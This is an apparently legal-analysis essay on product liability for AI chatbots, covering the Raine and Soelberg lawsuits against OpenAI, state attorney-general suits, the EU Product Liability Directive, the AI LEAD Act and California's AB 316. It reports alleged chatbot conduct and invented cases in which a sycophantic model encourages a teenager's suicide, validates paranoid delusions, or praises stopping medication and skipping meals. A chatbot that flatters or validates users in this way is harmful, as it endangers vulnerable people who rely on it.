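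The plaintiffs would still like to keep the consumer-expectations test, which needs fewer experts. Under *Soule*, they can do so only if jurors can judge the failure from everyday experience. The Raines' claim has a good chance of qualifying, because jurors do not need to understand reward signals to judge a chatbot that encourages a child to die, though they would need experts on whether it caused the death. A claim that ChatGPT was generally too agreeable is less suitable for the test, because ordinary users disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be.

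### The change to the rules on self-harm

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened ChatGPT's behaviour rules before Adam died. They say the company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard and encourage them to seek support. In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and listed it instead among risky situations in which the model should take care.

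If this is right, the Raines can point to an alternative design that OpenAI had already written and used, so the company could hardly argue that it was infeasible. The change would also support their negligence claim, because someone at OpenAI must have considered how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users and decided to change the rule.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the new rule. A person in distress may feel rejected by a flat refusal, and a counsellor would not normally hang up on them. The published Model Spec also still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm, so the replies that the Raines complain of would have broken the new rules as well as the old ones.

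That makes it uncertain how much the change mattered. The Raines would have to show that the new wording led OpenAI to train GPT-4o differently, and that the older approach would have produced safer replies in conversations as long as Adam's. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This admission may help the family more than the wording of the rules, because it describes a weakness in the model and not just in the instructions.

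### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's first defence, in filings quoted by National Law Review, is that ChatGPT is "a software-based service". If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims fail and neither design test applies. The families could still win on their negligence claims. K.G.M. won her case against Meta and Google on negligence alone, after Kuhl had ruled that their platforms were not products. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats such a finding as dispositive, which overstates its effect on the lawsuits as a whole.

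The families reply that they are suing over design choices. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents several of them, calls these "deliberate design decisions" that put "emotional intimacy over safety". Kuhl's ruling does not bind Schulman, and Kuhl's reasons apply only partly to ChatGPT. ChatGPT adapts to each user, as a social media feed does, but everyone who uses a given version gets the same trained model. OpenAI also cannot say, as Facebook can, that its users mainly come for what other people have posted. The families have the better argument about the model and its safeguards, although a California appeal court may have to settle the question.

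The second defence is misuse. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's death at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safety measures. The Raines' lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in exactly the way it was programmed to act.

This looks weak as a complete defence. California's standard jury instructions excuse a manufacturer only if the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI can hardly claim that it could not foresee a teenager using a free chatbot without permission, or a user writing about suicide, a subject it had written rules about. A term of use that the product does not enforce is also closer to a warning than to a safeguard. Tesla had a similar difficulty in *Benavides*,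 where the manual restricted Autopilot to certain roads but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.

Misuse could still reduce what a family receives. Since 1978, California juries have been able to lower damages in strict liability cases by the injured person's share of the fault. Jurors may not want to assign much fault to a 16-year-old, but an adult who knowingly bypassed a safeguard would be in a weaker position.

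OpenAI's third defence is that other things caused the death. It said that Adam had serious risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The families answer that ChatGPT only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not its only cause. The referrals help OpenAI as evidence that it had built a safeguard that often worked, but they also help the families as evidence that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and still allowed the conversations to continue.

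Causation is probably the families' hardest problem. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve a negligent defendant of liability. In 1960 a California appeal court made an exception where the defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse. So it may matter that several families blame ChatGPT for the illness as well as the death. Zane Shamblin's parents, for example, allege that GPT-4o caused both their 23-year-old son's mental illness and his suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). A family whose child was already very ill would have to rely more on evidence that ChatGPT made the illness worse or encouraged the suicide at the critical moment.

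Complete transcripts give these plaintiffs an advantage that few others have. There was no record of what Barbara Izzarelli was thinking when she lit a cigarette, but an expert could follow a ChatGPT user's state of mind through months of messages. The transcripts include only the thoughts the user shared with ChatGPT, however, so OpenAI will also want medical records and testimony from friends and relatives.

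### The Soelberg murder-suicide

Two lawsuits concern harm to someone other than the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates say he had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours and it had confirmed his delusions, including the belief that his mother was spying on him. First County Bank, executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco in December 2025, and that case is in the coordinated group. Later that month Emily Lyons, administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court.

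Lyons states the consumer-expectations claim directly. The Daily Journal quotes her allegation that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and so put people the user had identified, including his family, at risk of violence. This is a plausible account of what people expect, but OpenAI could answer that ordinary people do not know how a chatbot should recognise psychosis or respond to it, which is a matter for psychiatrists and engineers.

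In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case. It argued that the suit duplicated the coordinated proceeding and would waste the court's resources, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). The Supreme Court's *Colorado River* doctrine sometimes allows a federal court to defer to a parallel state case.

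Chief Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal case to proceed on 13 April, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The two estates were suing the same companies on the same legal grounds, but he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. A jury might find that the model encouraged delusions that led to violence against Adams without finding that it caused Soelberg's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims might also differ, because OpenAI could have known about the danger to users but not to the people around them.

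Seeborg decided only that both cases could proceed at once. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether it caused either death. Two courts may now apply California's design tests to the same model and reach different conclusions. His distinction between the deaths matters more to causation than to design. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider the dangers of a design as a whole, so each estate could argue that the risks of violence and suicide both count against GPT-4o.

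Some of OpenAI's defences look weaker against Adams's estate. Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use, and California has allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims since 1969. Like the two pedestrians in *Benavides*, she did nothing that the defendant could call misuse. OpenAI can still argue that Soelberg alone was responsible for killing her.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It denies that it had any way of knowing the gunman's plans, or that the law required it to warn anyone about him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether that defence succeeds will probably depend on what each user wrote. If Soelberg repeatedly told ChatGPT that his mother was a threat, as the estates allege, the person in danger was unusually easy to identify. The law firm Edelson (2026),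 which represents the Raines and First County Bank, filed seven more cases in April for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Why the states sued over safety claims

State attorneys general have mostly taken a different route. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with an image, cited to OpenAI's web page for parents, followed by the words "Not so." Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share many identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts.

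In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They object particularly to what OpenAI told parents, and they include the app's age ratings of 12 and over and 13 and over among the misleading assurances. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite GPT-4o's sycophancy, which the families call a design defect, as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

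Consumer-protection laws suit this kind of case because they generally prohibit misleading or unfair conduct in selling services as well as goods. A state does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, find a reasonable alternative design, or weigh injuries against needless refusals. It can usually win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest thing for the Raines to prove. The free-speech defence is also weaker because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

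The state must identify what OpenAI told people and show that it was misleading. OpenAI could argue that a general assurance of safety is only a sales pitch, or that it published its models' known failings. A specific statement about parental controls is much easier to test. To prove such a statement was false, the state may use the same experts and internal documents as the families, but it does not have to persuade a jury that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT differently.

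Part of Florida's complaint still raises the design question. The complaint includes four counts of deceptive or unfair practices, two of negligence and two of product liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. PPC Land (2026) reports ten counts in all, including fraud and public nuisance. If a Florida judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the deception counts can continue without the product claims.

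Florida also seeks different remedies. It wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which could add up quickly for a product with so many users. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that welcomed the suit. Such penalties normally go to the state, so a bereaved family would still have to bring its own case for compensation.

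A state's victory could help such a family at first. The advertising that misled parents would also be evidence of what ordinary consumers expected, much as Pariente reasoned about manufacturers' marketing in *Aubin*. But if OpenAI then had to stop calling ChatGPT safe, or had to publish prominent warnings, people might expect less of it. Families injured later would then find the consumer-expectations test harder to meet, though they could still use the risk-benefit test.

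## The European Product Liability Directive: one test based on expected safety

Warnings that lower consumers' expectations can weaken an American design claim, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive should largely avoid that problem. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, whatever they actually expect. The directive also settles most of the dispute over whether software is a product.

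### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), explains the articles but does not have the same legal force. The preamble expressly covers AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT is "a software-based service" would therefore probably fail in Europe. Free products also count if a business supplies them, and open-source software is exempt only when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

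A developer could get more help from a different sentence in the preamble, under which information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice injured her skin, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

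A chatbot that gave the same advice seems different, because its software generates the words. The preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits a model producing a dangerous reply. But no European court has decided the point, and a court may have to distinguish design from expression, much as Conway did in *Garcia*.

### When the new rules apply

The directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the text covered only products launched after 9 December, so neither the old directive nor the new one applied to products launched on that day.

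Many countries were late in putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and found no public progress in five countries, including Spain and Portugal. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian claimant might have to rely on the older national law, which judges would interpret to match the directive as far as they could.

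Products launched earlier stay under the old rules. This is awkward for a chatbot like ChatGPT, which has been available since 2022 but has run on many different models. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

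A developer could answer that it had always planned to replace its models. The claimant would do better to argue that each new model is a new product, since developers name, test and release each one separately.

### What people are entitled to expect

Article 7 applies one test to every kind of defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. European courts therefore do not have to decide whether a chatbot's "intended design" is its behaviour rules or its training recipe, a choice that could determine the type of defect in an American case.

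The word "entitled" separates this test from the American consumer-expectations test. According to the preamble, a court should assess objectively what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. A court can therefore decide how safe a new product, such as a chatbot, ought to be before the public has settled views about it. The test also limits the value of disclaimers, because according to the preamble a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". R.J. Reynolds's argument that everybody knew about the dangers of smoking would be weaker under this test, though a well-known danger could still affect what people are entitled to expect.

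The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Evidence of one is still useful, but Article 7 prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists or appears later. GPT-5's lower sycophancy score could therefore support a claim that GPT-4o was defective, but it would not be enough on its own.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the Directive lists. The table gives an example of how each might apply to a chatbot.

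| Factor in Article 7 | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Presentation and characteristics, including design and instructions | A slogan that presents the chatbot as a caring friend |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | A child using it without permission |
| Ability to keep learning or acquire new features | A memory that makes it agree more with one user over time |
| Foreseeable effects of connected products | An email account from which it can send messages |
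| The time of release, or the time when the maker gave up control | An update two years after the launch |
| Safety requirements, including cybersecurity | A legal duty to protect the chatbot from hackers |
| A recall or other safety intervention | The developer's withdrawal of a flattering update |
| Needs of the intended users | Stricter limits on a tutor for young children |
| Failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage | A self-harm alarm that misses an explicit message |

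Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The preamble's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. These would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides* and the Raines' case. A recall is only evidence of a defect and does not create a presumption of one, so a developer can withdraw a bad update without conceding liability.

### Learning and updates

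A manufacturer that designs a product to keep learning has a weaker case for avoiding liability on the ground that the product's behaviour was unexpected. According to the preamble, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The articles still require a defect, so a developer is not automatically liable for every harmful surprise. A harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, would not be a defect.

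The factor only partly fits today's chatbots. The numbers inside a model usually stay fixed while people use it, and the chatbot's behaviour changes because the app uses earlier conversations or the developer installs a new version. The rules on updates probably matter more. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a cloud chatbot rarely gives up control.

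A manufacturer's control over a product after release affects both the standard and the defences. If a developer still controls a chatbot it released in 2027, a court can take account of what people were entitled to expect in 2029. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It cannot use this defence when the cause is software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, is the kind of change this exception covers. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a developer that leaves a known danger in a running chatbot takes a considerable legal risk.

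### The pacemaker ruling

A dangerous AI model may injure only a few of its users. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar uncertainty about pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* in 2015, under the old directive. In 2005 the company's German arm told doctors that a seal in its pacemakers might gradually degrade and drain the battery early, and recommended that they consider replacing the devices, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). Health insurers sued over the cost of the operations. Nobody had examined the removed pacemakers before disposing of them, so no one could prove that a particular one was faulty.

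The court held that if devices from one group or production series have a potential defect, judges may classify them all as defective. According to Courthouse News, the court reasoned that pacemaker patients are so vulnerable that they may expect an especially high level of safety. The company also had to pay for replacements needed to restore that level. The European insurers did not need to have the devices taken apart, whereas Millentine Coates lost her airbag case in the United States partly because nobody had taken apart the control module.

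The ruling's scope is uncertain. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) considered it limited to life-sustaining medical devices but noted that national courts might apply it to other products. The new directive's preamble applies the principle to a product from the same series as one "already proven to be defective", and again uses life-sustaining devices as its example.

Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot gets the same trained model, so a finding that the version is defective should cover all of them even without *Boston Scientific*. The ruling would help a claimant more by supporting the argument that a raised risk of failure can itself be a defect. A chatbot may answer the same dangerous question well once and badly the next time, and the good answer would not prove that the model was safe. But each claimant still needs to have suffered damage, as the pacemaker patients did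 when they needed surgery. A chatbot user can usually switch to a corrected version at no cost.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 of the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential. The court may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.

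American litigants already have broad access to each other's documents, but many European litigants do not. Reed Smith notes that the Belgian government accepts that the directive goes beyond Belgium's existing rules, and warns companies that many member states do not protect the advice of in-house lawyers from disclosure. National laws will still differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's covers only how a company presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. Neither draft clearly lets a claimant make a developer retrain its model as an experiment.

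Article 10 then allows several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect.
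- The court presumes a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

The presumption for obvious malfunctions would help little more than the American malfunction theory does in a case about a fluent, flattering chatbot, since the preamble's example of such a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. The presumption for difficult cases is much more promising. According to the preamble, machine learning is one source of the required complexity, and a person suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

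This relief is smaller than what *Barker* gave California plaintiffs. In California, once a design has caused an injury, the manufacturer must justify the design, whereas a European claimant must first show that a defect is likely. Hilbert's proposal to presume a defect after any foreseeable kind of harm also goes further than the directive. The EU's lawmakers wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. They did not define "likely". The relief is greatest in countries that normally require a high degree of probability. It may add little in Ireland, where a civil claimant already needs to show only that something is more likely than not.

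### Risks that nobody could discover

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer's own ignorance is not a defence. The relevant period covers both the launch and any later time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps running a chatbot after researchers publish a new way to find a dangerous trait can hardly rely on what people knew at launch.

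The defence depends on whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. In 2001 an English judge, Burton, refused a similar defence to suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they could not tell which bags did. A chatbot's tendency to invent facts is also a known danger that appears unpredictably, so the defence would probably fail, however hard the tendency is to remove. The defence would suit a trait like the broad misbehaviour that Betley's team found after training a model on insecure code, but only before researchers knew how to look for it. Even then, the developer would have to prove that broad testing could not have found the problem.

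Member states may depart from this defence within limits. Finland has long excluded it, and its draft continues to do so, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable defect.

### An invented injury

Suppose an American company launches a chatbot in Germany in February 2027. In June the company installs an update that makes the chatbot more agreeable. In July Jonas, a teacher with bipolar disorder, tells the chatbot that he feels well and wants to stop taking his medication. The chatbot praises his decision for several days. He stops, becomes manic and spends six weeks in hospital. He loses €8,000 in pay and, while manic, spends €15,000 on things he does not need.

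The first stage is simple. The chatbot is software that reached the market after the start date, and Germany has passed the necessary law. Jonas can sue the American company, or possibly its importer or authorised representative in Europe. The directive covers his mania because it is medically recognised damage to psychological health.

Jonas gives the court his transcripts and medical records, which should make the claim plausible, and asks for the company's tests. In those tests, which simulated conversations with patients who wanted to stop their medication, the chatbot supported the decision 4 per cent of the time before the update and 22 per cent afterwards. If the company had refused to hand them over, the court would have presumed that the chatbot was defective.

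To decide whether the chatbot was defective, the court would consider how the company advertised it, whether the company could foresee that ill people would use it, and how the update changed it. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough to make it safe. Jonas has a good case, because the public is entitled to expect that a general chatbot will not repeatedly encourage a patient to abandon treatment. The earlier version's 4 per cent shows that the company could do better, though Jonas did not have to identify a safer alternative.

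Causation is harder to prove because Jonas was already thinking of stopping his medication. About 18 of every 22 patients whom the updated chatbot encouraged (82 per cent) would not have received that encouragement from the older version. If a psychiatrist estimates a 70 per cent chance that Jonas would have kept taking his medication without the encouragement, the chance that the update caused his illness is about 57 per cent (0.82 × 0.70). That is probably too low for the usual German standard of proof, but it may be enough to make causation "likely". With an estimate of 60 per cent, the result would be 49 per cent, and Jonas would struggle to show even that.

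The company's defences look weak. It controlled the update, so it does not matter that the defect arose after the launch. Researchers had also known for years how to test for sycophancy. The company's terms of use cannot exclude liability. The court could reduce Jonas's compensation if he was at fault for ignoring his doctor, although his illness would weaken that argument.

He should recover his lost pay, and Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft law also allowed compensation for pain and suffering. His claim to the €15,000 is less certain, but the directive covers all material losses that result from a psychological injury, and reckless spending is a common symptom of mania. If the same chatbot had persuaded a healthy neighbour to buy shares that then lost €15,000, the neighbour would recover nothing under the directive.

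### A vague test with gaps

Jonas's case also shows how vague the test is. The public may be entitled to better than 22 per cent, but nothing in Article 7 determines whether 4 per cent would be acceptable. The new list of factors gives judges more to consider but no way of ranking them. Britain's Consumer Protection Act, which implemented the 1985 directive, has used almost the same test for decades. Yet the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, still finds uncertainty about what courts should consider. According to its *Product liability* page, there are also few reported cases, and claimants can struggle to prove defects in complex products.

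A judge who had to choose an acceptable rate would probably ask how low developers could get it and what other users would lose, which would reintroduce risk-utility reasoning. English judges have disagreed about whether to allow this. In the hepatitis case, Burton held that the public was entitled to clean blood and refused to consider whether the suppliers could have avoided the infection. In a 2016 case about an artificial hip that had fractured, another judge held that a product's benefits and how easily its maker could have avoided the risk might be relevant.

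The second approach seems more workable for chatbots, since no developer can promise that a model will never give a harmful answer. The European test can still differ from the American one under this approach, because a judge can consider what was feasible without making the claimant prove a particular alternative, and can find a product too dangerous even when nobody knows how to improve it. But if judges give feasibility too much weight, claimants will in practice need the expensive experts that the test was meant to make unnecessary.

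The exclusion of purely financial loss is a clearer gap. The preamble also excludes privacy breaches and discrimination when they are the only harm. Together, these exclusions leave out much of the harm that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, could cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the client to bear an AI agent's losses. The directive would make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. To recover that money, the client would have to rely on a contract or other national law.

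In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wanted the new rules to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive generally applies only after a company has put a product on the market or into commercial use.

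Britain is reviewing its own law, although Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. In October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed treating AI systems and the design features of social media platforms as products. It also proposed a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, and a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year.

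## The AI LEAD Act and other proposals to write the test into law

Britain's Law Commission wants AI systems to count as products, as they do under the European directive. In the United States, individual judges still decide whether they do, but the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle the question nationwide and create a federal right to sue the developer of a harmful AI system. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

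### What counts as a product and as its design

The bill makes every "artificial intelligence system" a product. The term covers any software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods". Boeing's hand-written MCAS would qualify along with ChatGPT. The methods can be "dynamic or static", so Kuhl's objection that a product must be static would not apply under the bill. The definition is probably too broad, since a spreadsheet that forecasts a shop's sales seems to meet it.

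The definition of "design" is the most useful part for trained systems. It covers the selection of training data, training, fine-tuning and testing, as well as the usual result of the development process, including "unexpected skills or behaviors". OpenAI's goblins and its model's flattery would therefore both be part of the design, and a court would not have to choose between the developer's plan and the system's behaviour. The word "usual" leaves a developer some room to argue that a reply seen once in a million conversations is not a usual result. This gives claimants another reason to base their case on a tendency rather than a single reply.

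OpenAI did not test its April 2025 update for sycophancy. Under the bill, a claimant could treat that omission as carelessness in the design, but would still have to show that a test would have led OpenAI to release something safer.

### Which test the bill adopts

A claimant could sue over careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a product in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care, and it covers foreseeable misuse.

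For careless design, Durbin and Hawley took their rule almost word for word from the 1998 Restatement. The claimant must normally prove a reasonable alternative design. This is the risk-utility test with the burden on the claimant, so it is harder to meet than California's version in *Barker*. The claimant does not need an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", if the product breaks a safety rule meant to reduce the risk in question, or if the facts support an inference of a defect under the malfunction theory, which the bill also copies from the Restatement. The bill does not include the consumer-expectations test.

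The bill is unclear on whether a strict liability claim also requires an alternative design. The requirement applies to design claims "as described in subsection (a)(1)", the paragraph on careless design. Strict liability is in paragraph (a)(4), and the bill does not define a "defective condition". That phrase comes from the 1965 Restatement, which many courts have applied through the consumer-expectations test. A claimant could therefore argue that jurors should consider what ordinary users expect, and that no alternative design is necessary.

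A developer would answer that the requirement covers "any liability action" over a product that is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design". Of the four grounds, only strict liability contains the words "unreasonably dangerous". The claimant's reading fits the cross-reference better, but it has the odd result that a claimant who alleges carelessness would usually have to prove more about the design than one who does not. Congress should say which test it wants. Otherwise, judges could spend years on the disagreement they already have under state law.

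### One injury under the bill

Suppose Leah, who is 15, uses a homework app that a small company has built on another developer's language model. An update has made the model more likely to flatter users. She tells the app she is trying to lose weight, and for several weeks it praises her for skipping meals. She collapses and spends three weeks in hospital. The model's developer already sells other customers a filter that would have blocked those replies.

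| Question | California law | A state that follows the 1998 Restatement | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Unsettled | Often unsettled | Yes |
| Must Leah prove a safer design? | No | Yes, in an ordinary case | Yes, in an ordinary claim of careless design; unclear for strict liability |
| Can the developer say that the danger was too obvious to need a warning? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the court presumes that it was not obvious to a minor |

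In California, Leah would gain most from the first row. If a judge followed Kuhl's reasoning, she would lose her strict liability claims under state law but keep the federal one. On the second question, California law is already better for her because it makes the developer justify its design. She would keep that advantage, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states keep stronger protections. In a Restatement state, she would still need to show an alternative design, and the filter is a good example because the developer was already selling it.

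The rule about obvious dangers applies only to warnings, so even an adult could bring a design claim over an obvious danger. The bill does not specify what evidence would overcome the presumption for minors. A developer might try to show that a particular 17-year-old understood the risk.

Leah would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. That period would not start until she turned 18, so she could sue until she turned 22. California normally allows only two years, also paused for minors. Any term of use that waived her rights or unreasonably limited the developer's liability would be unenforceable.

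The app's maker is a "deployer", a person or company that operates an AI system or offers it to others. It would be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. Telling the model to act as a friendly tutor probably would not count, because the developer would expect customers to do that. If the app's maker asked to be dismissed from the case, the court would have to agree as long as the developer was taking part and could pay. But if the developer were bankrupt or outside the court's reach, the app's maker could have to pay everything the developer would have owed. This protects Leah, but it puts the cost on a small company that had no part in training the model.

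Her hardest task would still be to prove that the design probably caused her illness, with no presumption like those in the European directive. The developer could also raise the free-speech defence from *Garcia*. The bill's findings describe it as regulating products "without implicating expressive speech", but a congressional finding cannot settle the constitutional question. The bill does not amend Section 230. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would repeal that statute after two years, according to Mondaq.

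The bill covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, a wider range of harm than the European directive covers. If the chatbot had persuaded Leah's father to put his savings into worthless shares, he could sue for the money.

### The arguments about the bill

The sponsors' main argument is about incentives. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin accuses companies of designing chatbots to protect their profits rather than their users, and predicts that lawsuits will force them to build in safety. In response to the objection that liability would slow innovation, the sponsors' summary of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, denies that innovation and safety are "mutually exclusive".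 That is true but does not address how much the liability would reduce innovation. The bill's supporters include two groups that would benefit from more lawsuits: the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that acts for families in these cases.

Developers can fairly object that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. A company cannot redesign a model that it has already withdrawn. The objection is stronger for purely financial losses, which many developers had little reason to expect to pay for, than for deaths and physical injuries, which state negligence law already required them to take reasonable care to avoid.

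The bill also has no exemption for free or open-source software, so a volunteer who published a small model could be liable as its developer. Congress could easily add an exemption like the one in the European directive.

Another objection is that companies would still face different rules in different states. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. The sponsors blame "unpredictable allocations of liability" for harm to industry, but their bill leaves stronger state rules in place. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September 2026 would instead impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. That would give companies more certainty, but a duty of care is a negligence standard, so injured people could be worse off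 if the override also covered strict liability.

Even some critics of state regulation would keep ordinary tort law. In a draft statute, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that varying state rules on how developers design and train models chill innovation, particularly for startups and open-source projects. But the statute would preserve the states' common law, including judge-made product liability. Ball's objection is therefore a better argument against detailed state regulation than against letting people sue.

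Insurance may be a more practical problem. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers are withdrawing from AI risks and proposes policies to create a proper market for AI insurance. Unlike a large developer, the maker of Leah's homework app could not pay many claims itself. Without insurance, the rule that makes it liable in place of a bankrupt developer would be especially hard on it.

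### California's AB 316

California has already passed a much smaller reform. AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026 to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The state Assembly gave final approval by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that labour unions supported the bill, while TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

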